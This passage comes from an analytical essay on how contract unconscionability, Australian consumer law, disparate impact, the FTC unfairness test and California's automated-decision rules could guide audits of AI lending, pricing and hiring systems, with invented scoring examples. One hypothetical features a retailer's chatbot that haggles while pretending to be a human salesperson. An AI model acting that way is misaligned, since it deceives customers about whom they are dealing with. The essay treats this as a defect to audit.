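The college argued that it had accepted a higher risk of its agents misleading people but had not intended them to do so. The judges dismissed its appeal. Chief Justice Gageler and Justice Jagot held that the law did not require this intention, because judges could consider a foreseeable increase in harm. Justice Gordon inferred an intention from the system itself. She reasoned that a company acts through its procedures, and that this one, to increase its profit, had removed procedures it knew protected students.

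Justice Edelman took a similar view. Both judges drew on the work of Elise Bant, a law professor who argues that the systems a company adopts reveal what it intends. Bant's *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability* (2024) suggests that the judges' reasoning could apply across civil and criminal law.

### Harm that no individual intended

Inferring intention from a system is useful in AI cases because often no individual decided to treat anyone badly. Cheong and Zou describe an algorithm that routinely gives worse terms to poorer customers because its data suggest they are less likely to object. No executive planned this, but a judge could hold the company responsible if it recognised the risk and either removed or never installed the checks that would have prevented it.

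But the evidence against the college was unusually strong. A partner company, Sero, had been running one of the college's online campuses without the safeguards. The college investigated in late 2014 and found that about 85% of the students who passed Sero's first deadline had never logged in. Its managers therefore had a good idea of what would happen when they removed the same safeguards from their own campus. An AI deployer would be in a comparable position if it switched off a price limit to raise revenue after its tests showed that the limit prevented gross overcharging.

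A deployer that never ran the tests would leave a judge with less evidence. Under the Australian statute, judges may consider whatever was reasonably foreseeable, so failing to test would not by itself protect a company. But the trial judge said the case would have been quite different if the college had been trying to protect students and had misjudged how to do it. Cheong and Zou write that the statute does not require knowledge, but acknowledge that a company's culpable state of mind still plays a key role in the decisions.

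Judges can learn about a company's state of mind from its records. Gordon's list of useful evidence includes staff pay criteria, audit results and the default settings on automated programs. For a machine learning system, the list should also include the goal developers trained it to pursue. If a company trains a pricing model only to maximise revenue and sets no limit on its prices, that is good evidence of what the company wanted, even though nobody chose any particular price.

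### People who agreed to nothing

Cheong and Zou's argument concerns people who enter contracts, but AI systems are also used to assess many people who never do. A rental applicant rejected by a screening program, for example, has no agreement with the landlord.

An agreement matters to the sliding scale because it gives judges something they can refuse to enforce. On the reasoning in *Kho*, the case of the mechanic who had four minutes to sign, it also gives the stronger party some permission to treat the weaker one less well than it otherwise could. The rejected tenant gave no such permission. An auditor who measured how freely she agreed would find that she had not agreed at all, and would find the same for every rejected applicant. The procedural side of the scale would never vary, so the outcome alone would decide every case.

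Where consent does not vary between AI deployments, an auditor can use the procedural side of the test to measure how well applicants can protect themselves. Some landlords tell applicants that software will assess them, give reasons for a refusal and correct wrong records, while others do none of these things. This changes the test, because a borrower who knowingly accepts a high rate gives the lender a reason to charge it, but an applicant who receives a clear explanation of a bad decision does not give anyone a reason to make it.

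Australia's statute partly solves the legal problem because it covers the "possible supply" of goods or services as well as completed sales. This means it can apply to someone who never becomes a customer. It also applied to the college's students, although the trial judge thought most of those the college could not reach probably did not know they were enrolled. A similar provision in Australia's financial services law could help someone who is refused a loan. But these rules cover only trade and commerce, so they are unlikely to help someone a welfare agency wrongly accuses of fraud.

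### Systems that change after signing

Under section 2-302, judges assess a contract as it stood when the parties made it. *Regulating AI-powered consumer contracts* (Lombardi, 2026) describes AI agents that can adjust an interest rate or level of service during a contract, in response to the customer's behaviour or market data, without a person approving each change. A loan that was fair when it was made could therefore become ruinous months later.

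American judges could deal with some of these changes under the existing rule. They could assess the clause that permits the changes by what it allows, so a clause that lets a lender's software set any rate would be one-sided from the first day. They could also treat each new rate as a new term with its own date. Australian judges don't need either approach, because their statute covers how a company carries out a contract as well as how it makes one.

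The timing rule protects companies from hindsight, and an auditor should keep that protection. She can judge each decision by what the deployer could reasonably have foreseen when the system made it. The Australian statute likewise bars judges from considering circumstances that were not foreseeable at the time.

A deployer can foresee more as results come in. The college kept claiming fees for a year after the change, although its records showed which students had never logged in. Mance's dissent in the Singapore case rests on a similar idea, that a company can act unconscionably by keeping money after learning how it was obtained. If a lender's records show in June that its model is overcharging people, the lender can't rely on the tests it ran in January.

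A single audit at release is not enough if the system or its customers change. The auditor needs to repeat it at set intervals and whenever the deployer alters the model. The EU's AI Act takes this approach with systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in lending and hiring. According to Lombardi, deployers will need both bias testing before release and monitoring afterwards.

### One contract or thousands

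The judges in Williams's case could look for unfairness in a single form, but finding unequal treatment requires comparing many customers.

A single student who never logged in did not prove the system unfair, since the college's figures show that more than a quarter of those who passed the deadline under the old process had not logged in either. But the number rose from about 225 in ten months to more than 5,200 in three months.

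Australia's statute handles this well because it applies to "a system of conduct or pattern of behaviour" even if nobody identifies a particular victim. American judges could partly do the same, because they already hear evidence about a contract's commercial setting. A borrower might use such evidence to show how the lender's software treated other people. But the ruling would normally cover only her contract, so correcting the system would take a regulator or a group lawsuit.

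The college case also suggests a standard of comparison for AI systems that have no obvious market price. The judges compared the college with itself before the change. The college called this a false comparison, but the trial judge held that the reasons for the change and its expected effects were part of the circumstances. An auditor could make a similar comparison by running the same applications through a system with a safeguard on and then off.

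This comparison shows only whether removing a safeguard makes things worse, not whether the system was fair before. Even under the college's old process, about 82% of students who passed the first deadline completed no part of their course. If a deployer never had safeguards, there is no better version to compare it with, so the auditor has to look at what similar deployers do.

### Before release or after a complaint

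Courts usually act after someone has suffered harm. Australia's consumer regulator brought the case against the college, so no student had to sue, but the final ruling came almost nine years after the college dropped its safeguards. An AI overseer may be able to act before a system reaches anyone.

The contract-law test adapts fairly easily to audits done before an AI system is released. Judges assess a contract as it stood at signing, so they try to set aside what happened afterward. An auditor working before release has no later events to set aside. She can read the notices, try the appeal process and check the safeguards, but she has to estimate the outcomes from past cases or a small trial.

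A reviewer of B2C2's software could have asked what the program would charge if nobody else was selling ether, found the answer in the code, and required a limit. Cheong and Zou point out that EU law already requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have controls against erroneous orders and to test and monitor their systems.

Estimates can be badly wrong when people respond to the new system. If the college had tested its plan on past applicants, it would have seen more of them staying enrolled past the deadline, but not agents sending in far more people, which raised enrolments to about twenty times their earlier monthly rate. A review before release can prevent some harm, but it can't replace checking what happens afterwards.

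### A remedy for people with no contract

Refusing to enforce a contract would have helped the buyers on Quoine's exchange, who wanted their bitcoin back, but it doesn't help a rejected job applicant.

To solve this, judges need a power that even a generous reading of contract law can't give them. The closest equivalent is to cancel the decision and make the deployer decide again without the fault, as courts already do with unlawful decisions by government agencies. This would work for a loan if the lender had kept enough records to find the people affected. It works less well for a job that someone else now holds, so in that case the applicant needs compensation.

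Australia's law adds financial penalties, which go to the government, not the people harmed. They give companies a reason to comply, and they can apply to individuals. The judges also held Blake Wills, the chief operating officer of the college's parent company, liable for his part in the changes. An overseer with the power to suspend an AI system can similarly protect future applicants, but suspending it doesn't help those it has already rejected.

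### Too vague to follow?

The most common complaint about unconscionability is that nobody can predict what it forbids. In a judgment quoted in barnoldlaw's *Birds and unconscionability* (2024), Edelman reported the criticism that the concept is as useful to a lawyer as the category "small brown bird" is to an ornithologist. He mentioned an earlier case about a shop that sold goods on credit, at up to three times their market value, to Aboriginal customers who could not read or do arithmetic. Three of his court's judges found this unconscionable and four did not. A software developer can hardly be expected to predict the answer when the country's most senior judges disagree about facts so close to those of Williams's case. The majority in *Quoine* favoured a narrow version of the doctrine partly because it gives people more certainty.

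The complaint is more serious for AI because a judge decides one case after the event, while a developer has to settle in advance how a system will treat perhaps millions of people. The sliding scale gives the developer no figure to test against, and no way to work out how much more the company may charge if it improves its notices.

A company that misjudges section 2-302 usually loses a clause or a contract, but one that misjudges the Australian statute can face a penalty, and so can its managers. The trial judge accepted that the penalties were a reason not to interpret the statute too loosely. Wills argued that he could not be liable unless he knew that the college's conduct was against conscience, but the judges held that it was enough for him to know the facts that made it so.

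But precise rules miss abuses their authors did not foresee. The government's guidelines for colleges did not require phone calls to applicants or the withdrawal of absent students. They did limit how early in a course the deadline could fall, and the college's agents earned their commission by getting people past it. The trial judge held that following the rules could count in a company's favour but did not settle the question. He also rejected the excuse that other colleges were doing the same. By contrast, employers can easily sidestep New York's precise definition of a covered hiring tool.

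Gordon answered the charge of vagueness by saying that judges take their values from the statute, which lists matters to consider. These include the parties' relative bargaining strength, whether the customer could understand the documents, what she would have paid elsewhere, and whether the company failed to disclose risks. A deployer can investigate most of these before release. But the list does not assign them weights, so a company cannot use it to determine where the line falls in a close case.

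The college's case was easy to decide. Three weeks before the change, its corporate services manager wrote to the chief executive to stress the importance of rigorous checks on new students and of withdrawing those the college could not reach. A small lender choosing between interest rates of 24% and 26% is unlikely to get such a clear warning, and a published limit would help it more than a flexible standard.

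## Rules for combining the two tests, with worked cases

An overseer who wants a written rule for combining process and outcomes can start from contract law's conventional approach or its sliding scale. Discrimination law, consumer protection law and California's new rules on automated decisions each combine the two differently.

### Either wrong is enough

As Gillis and colleagues explain, the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act each prohibit both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and an applicant needs to prove only one. A lender that scores Black applicants by a separate formula therefore can't use equal approval rates as a defense, and a lender with an unjustified gap in approval rates can't defend it by showing that it applied its formula evenly.

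Unequal results alone do not prove disparate impact, because the lender can justify a gap during the three steps of a claim. An overseer who borrows this rule should count only the part of a gap that the deployer can't justify.

The either-suffices rule fits people who agreed to nothing, such as rejected job applicants. They never gave the deployer permission to treat them badly, so a careful procedure does not excuse a discriminatory result.

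The Justice Department's June opinion on employment would leave little of this rule. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, quotes the department as calling the EEOC's approach a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". Outcomes would then count only as evidence of intentional discrimination, no longer as a separate wrong. Burrows (2026), the EEOC's former chair, takes a different view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She argues that under civil rights law, the question is whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. She adds that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. If so, a test for intent will often find none.

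### Harm that customers could not avoid

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair business practices. In the 1970s it used this power against whatever it thought violated public policy, which, as the FTC later recounted, caused "consternation in Congress". In a letter to two senators, the FTC (1980) then set out three conditions for calling an injury to consumers unfair, and Congress wrote them into law in 1994:

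1. The injury must be substantial.
2. Consumers could not reasonably have avoided it.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it.

The FTC has "no authority" to call a practice unfair unless the practice meets all three conditions, according to the statute as quoted in *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024).

A substantial injury usually means lost money, and hurt feelings ordinarily don't count. But a small harm to a large number of people can be enough, which matters for software because one system can affect many people. If a retailer's pricing system overcharges two million customers by $3 each, they lose $6 million in total, yet no judge would find any one of those sales unconscionable.

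The requirement that consumers could not avoid the harm serves as a procedural test. The FTC expects people to compare offers and refuse bad ones, so it steps in mainly when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to free choice. In one old case, a company's servicemen dismantled people's furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy something. Withholding price information can also be such an obstacle. The FTC does not expect customers to hire experts or sue to protect themselves.

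A seller can cause unavoidable harm without tricking anyone. Reading a harsh loan term doesn't help a borrower avoid it if every lender's form contains it. The FTC once banned several harsh terms in consumer loans, including wage assignments, which let a lender collect from a borrower's pay without going to court. Lenders objected that the agency could intervene only if someone had deceived, coerced or misinformed the borrower, but the D.C. Circuit (1985) upheld the ban.

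A bad process that hurts nobody is not unfair under this test. The commissioners once listed "unethical or unscrupulous" conduct as a separate ground, but they had never relied on it alone and said they never would. A company that passes its chatbot off as a person while charging ordinary prices would probably not violate the unfairness test. It might still violate the separate ban on deception, which covers misleading a reasonable customer about something that matters to her choice.

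### Two legal tests on the same models

The FTC's test and disparate impact can both raise the question of whether a lender should have used a fairer model. Gillis and colleagues simulated the outcome under each test. They measured the gap in favourable predictions between white and non-white people in 1994 census records and recent Boston mortgage applications, and between men and women in the German Credit data.

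For each dataset, the researchers trained many models of five common types, some with techniques that shrink gaps between groups. They kept between 250 and 464 models, all within 10% of the best model's accuracy. One model represented the lender's current choice, and the researchers checked which of the others would pass each test as a replacement.

Let L be the accuracy the lender would lose by switching and G the reduction in the gap, both in percentage points. The simulation accepted an alternative if

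disparate impact: L ≤ t, with t up to 2 points

unfairness: L ≤ c × G, with c between 0.25 and 1

Disparate impact here limits how much accuracy the lender has to give up, however much the disadvantaged group would gain. Unfairness instead sets how much of the gap the new model must close for each point of accuracy lost, which is four points if c is 0.25 and one point if c is 1.

The two tests accepted many of the same models but disagreed about others. In the census data, one model narrowed the gap by only 0.75 points and reduced accuracy by slightly less than one point. It passed the more lenient versions of disparate impact but failed every version of unfairness, because it lost more in accuracy than it gained in equality. In the German data, some models almost eliminated the gap but lost 4.5 points of accuracy. That is more than any version of disparate impact allowed, though the unfairness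 test can accept that loss in exchange for the smaller gap. In the mortgage data, one model passed only disparate impact and another only unfairness. A third passed both because it was more accurate and more equal than the lender's own model, which was possible because the researchers chose a starting model with room for improvement.

The tests may also have different thresholds. The lender's model for the German data had a gap of between 10 and 15 points. If the threshold is 10 points for disparate impact and 15 for "substantial injury", the gap meets the first but not the second. Gillis and colleagues stress that regulators have not set either threshold.

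The simulation is most useful for showing how much depends on t and c. It is less useful for showing how to combine process with outcomes, because it leaves out the step where a lender defends its practice and doesn't consider whether customers could have avoided the harm. Regulators have argued that nobody can reasonably avoid discrimination, since people can't change their race and rarely know what the software did. If that is right, the FTC's procedural condition is always met in discrimination cases, and the test depends entirely on results. The mortgage data also record whether a lender approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid, so a model could score well by repeating lenders' past mistakes.

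It is also unclear whether the unfairness test covers discrimination. The FTC first used it that way in 2022, against a group of car dealerships. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried something similar, but a federal court struck down its policy in 2023 and the bureau dropped its appeal in 2025. Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive practices, and nearly all of these laws let consumers sue. However, a 2018 survey that Gillis and colleagues cite found that seven states exempted most lenders.

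### Good results in place of an opt-out

California lets a business skip a procedure if its results are good. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) cover businesses that use software to make significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing and jobs, without meaningful human involvement. From January 1, 2027, these businesses must offer an opt-out or an appeal to a person who can change the decision.

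Under another exception, employers and schools need not offer an opt-out from a hiring or admissions tool if they use it solely to judge how well someone would perform and it "works for the business's purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate". A similar exception covers software that assigns work or sets pay.

The draft rules required the business to have evaluated the tool for accuracy and discrimination, and to have adopted policies, procedures and training to keep it working properly. A California Privacy Protection Agency fact sheet on the draft labelled the exception "Evaluation". The final version dropped the evaluation, policies and training, and required only the results they were meant to produce. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains the change as a flexible standard that simplifies compliance.

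An employer can therefore rely on the exception without having tested anything. It still has to notify applicants, explain the tool's logic to those who ask, and carry out a risk assessment. But the agency also removed testing from the assessment's required contents and left it as something a business may consider. If an employer has never compared its selection rates, nobody knows whether it qualifies for the exception until someone investigates.

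The exception also denies individuals a protection because of how a tool treats people on average. Suppose a hiring tool works well and treats every group equally, but mistakes one applicant for someone else. An appeal would correct the mistake, but she has no right to one under these rules. Nobody has to reconsider the decision, although she can ask how the tool processed her data.

In practice the exception may not cover many tools. Ogletree Deakins, a law firm that represents employers, points out that companies also use screening software to look for fraud and identity theft, which may put a tool outside the exception. Lenders have no such exception and must offer an opt-out or an appeal. The rules may not apply to smaller companies at all. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that they apply only to businesses that have more than about $28 million in yearly revenue, hold data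 on at least 100,000 people or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

The bargain works in one direction only. A good result can excuse a missing opt-out, but no opt-out or appeal excuses unlawful discrimination.

### Four rules in numbers

Suppose an auditor scores each deployment's procedural defects (P) and substantive defects (S) from 0 (none) to 1 (as bad as possible). These illustrative scores make it easy to see how the rules differ, but courts don't use them, and there is no agreed way to measure unfairness on such a scale.

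| Rule | A deployment fails if | Closest legal model |
|---|---|---|
| Both required | P ≥ 0.5 and S ≥ 0.5 | Conventional approach to unconscionability |
| Sliding scale with minimums | P + S ≥ 1, with P ≥ 0.1 and S ≥ 0.1 | California contract law |
| Sliding scale without minimums | P + S ≥ 1 | Courts that use a scale but will also act on one extreme defect |
| Either suffices | P ≥ 0.7 or S ≥ 0.7 | Discrimination law |

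The FTC's test and California's opt-out exception don't fit in the table. The FTC's test doesn't fit because it also weighs benefits, and the exception doesn't fit because it determines whether a business owes a duty, not whether the business acted unfairly.

The following three deployments are invented. A lender's software offers loans at 200% interest. It shows the rate in large type, gives borrowers a week to decide, and lets them negotiate (P = 0.05, S = 0.97). A retailer's chatbot haggles over prices while pretending to be a human salesperson, but customers end up paying about what other shops charge (P = 0.85, S = 0.20). An insurer's website reveals an important exclusion only after customers have entered their payment details, and the insurer charges well above its rivals' prices (P = 0.55, S = 0.55).

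| Rule | Lender (0.05, 0.97) | Retailer (0.85, 0.20) | Insurer (0.55, 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Sliding scale with minimums | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Sliding scale without minimums | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Either suffices | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Each rule gives a different set of verdicts on the three cases. The lender passes under the sliding scale with minimums only because its process is nearly faultless. The insurer fails under every rule except the one based on a single severe defect.

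Now suppose the retailer adds a line in small type saying that the salesperson is an AI, and the auditor lowers P from 0.85 to 0.75. The total falls from 1.05 to 0.95, and the retailer passes under both sliding scales. It still passes under the both-required rule and still fails under the either-suffices rule. Two competent auditors could easily differ by 0.10 in scoring P for such a disclosure.

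Sliding scales are more sensitive to such disagreements because they add two uncertain numbers. If each score could be wrong by 0.1, the total could be wrong by 0.2. Such errors could change any of the three verdicts under either sliding scale, only the insurer's under the rule that requires both defects, and none under the either-suffices rule. This is partly because of the scores chosen for these invented cases, since an insurer at 0.65 on both scores would be a close case under the either-suffices rule too.

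### Minimums and exchange rates

A minimum of 0.1 matters only when the other score is above 0.9, because otherwise a score below the minimum can't bring the total to 1. It therefore protects only deployers with an almost maximal defect of the other kind, such as the lender charging 200%.

A minimum for P may not protect even that lender, depending on how the auditor scores an ordinary take-it-or-leave-it contract. If the lender stopped negotiating and the auditor followed California's courts by giving every such contract a small unfairness score, say 0.1, the total would be 1.07 and the lender would fail. An overseer who adopts a minimum for P should therefore decide at the start how to score these contracts.

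She could also set a minimum for S but not for P. The lender would then fail, while a company with a terrible process and ordinary terms would pass. Courts do something close to this in practice.

A sliding scale also lets a deployer trade better notices for worse terms. A lender whose P score is 0.5 must keep S below 0.5, but if it rewrites its screens and brings P down to 0.2, it can let S rise to just under 0.8. Clear screens are cheap and customers seldom read them, so the trade benefits the lender at the borrower's expense. The overseer could address this by keeping the scale and also failing any deployment whose S is 0.7 or more.

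Nor does the principle that more of one defect requires less of the other tell her to add the scores. She could multiply them and fail any deployment where

P × S ≥ 0.25

An overseer who multiplies the two scores gets the same result as one who adds them when both scores are 0.5. Like the overseer who adds, she needs less of one defect to fail a deployment when there is more of the other. But the products are 0.05 for the lender, 0.17 for the retailer and 0.30 for the insurer, so only the insurer fails, the same outcome as when both defects are required. Two judges who both say they use a sliding scale could therefore reach different verdicts on the lender and the retailer.

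### Counting each defect once

Adding scores works only if the auditor counts each defect once. California's Supreme Court corrected a double count in *Fuentes* when it treated blurry type as a purely procedural fault. Suppose the auditor thinks hiding an AI is so objectionable that it also makes the retailer's deals bad, and raises S from 0.20 to 0.50. The retailer now fails even the both-required rule, although its prices haven't changed.

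To decide where a defect belongs, she can ask whether the outcome would change if the deployer corrected the process. If customers who knew they were dealing with an AI would have paid the same prices, the concealment belongs in P alone. If they would have bargained harder and paid $20 less, the $20 overcharge belongs in S, and the concealment still counts only once, in P.

The same mistake can happen in reverse. Some judges infer a flawed choice from an absurd price, which is sensible when nobody recorded the sale. But an auditor who can replay the lender's screens has better evidence. If she still raises P because the interest rate is high, she counts the harsh rate twice. The rate would also push the lender past the minimum for P, so that minimum would never protect anyone.

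### Who has to prove what

An auditor often can't find out one of the scores. The retailer might refuse to hand over its sales records, so she knows that P is 0.85 but doesn't know S. If the complainant has to prove that the prices were unfair, S stays at 0, the total is 0.85, and the retailer passes either sliding scale. If the retailer has to prove that they were fair, S starts at 1 and the retailer fails. An S of 0.15 would be enough to fail it, so the result here depends more on who has the burden of proof than on the formula.

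The legal models also differ on who bears the burden of proof. The person resisting a contract normally has to prove that it is unconscionable, and the FTC has to prove its case about injury. Disparate impact law divides the burden between worker and employer, and Nancy Kim's proposal for click-through terms would put it on the company. California's text doesn't specify who must prove that a hiring tool works and doesn't discriminate, though courts commonly require whoever relies on an exception to show that it applies.

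It makes sense to put each burden of proof on whoever holds the records. The deployer holds the prices, test results and logs, and losing for lack of evidence would give it a reason to collect some. But a small shop shouldn't have to document its fairness every time somebody complains. An overseer could require the complainant to show something, such as a hidden term or a suspicious price, before asking the deployer for its records.

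A rejected applicant who must produce an alternative model that works equally well will usually fail for lack of data. Gillis and colleagues note that the federal housing department rejected that requirement in a 2013 rule and again in 2023, asking only for evidence that the alternative was not "hypothetical or speculative".

### Which audit to do first

The rule for combining scores also determines how often an overseer needs to pay for both audits. If a deployment fails only when it has both defects, she can stop after a first score below 0.5, because the deployment has passed. If either defect is enough to fail it, she can stop after a first score of 0.7 or more. Under a sliding scale with minimums, she can stop only if the first score is below 0.1. Without minimums, she has to pay for both audits nearly every time.

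The best order depends on what each audit costs and how likely it is to settle the case. Suppose a process audit costs $20,000 and an outcome audit $60,000. The expected cost of starting with one audit is

cost of the first + (chance that it doesn't settle the case × cost of the second)

When both defects are required, the process audit might have a 70% chance of finding a score below 0.5 and the outcome audit an 80% chance. Starting with the process then costs $38,000 on average, and starting with outcomes costs $64,000. When either defect suffices, the overseer is looking for a severe fault, which the process audit might have a 5% chance of finding and the outcome audit a 30% chance. Starting with the process then costs $77,000 on average, and starting with outcomes costs $74,000, so she should begin with outcomes. In general, she should divide each audit's cost by its chance of settling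 the case and start with the audit that has the lower result.

The California agency estimated that its rules on automated decisions would cost the 5,233 businesses they cover about $448 million over ten years, or roughly $8,600 a year each. Either of the invented audits would cost far more, so an overseer who demanded both from every business would multiply the cost of compliance.

An auditor can usually save more time by splitting each audit into quick and slow checks. Reading a deployer's notices and going through its screens takes a day or two, and so does counting approvals and average prices from its records. Examining how a model weighs its inputs, or lending to a random sample of refused applicants to see who repays, takes much longer. The quick checks from both audits should come first, unless the system has not been released and has no outcomes to count. They would catch the lender's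 200% rate in an afternoon. A single conversation with the retailer's chatbot would reveal that it was impersonating a human, as long as the auditor already knew that no human was answering.
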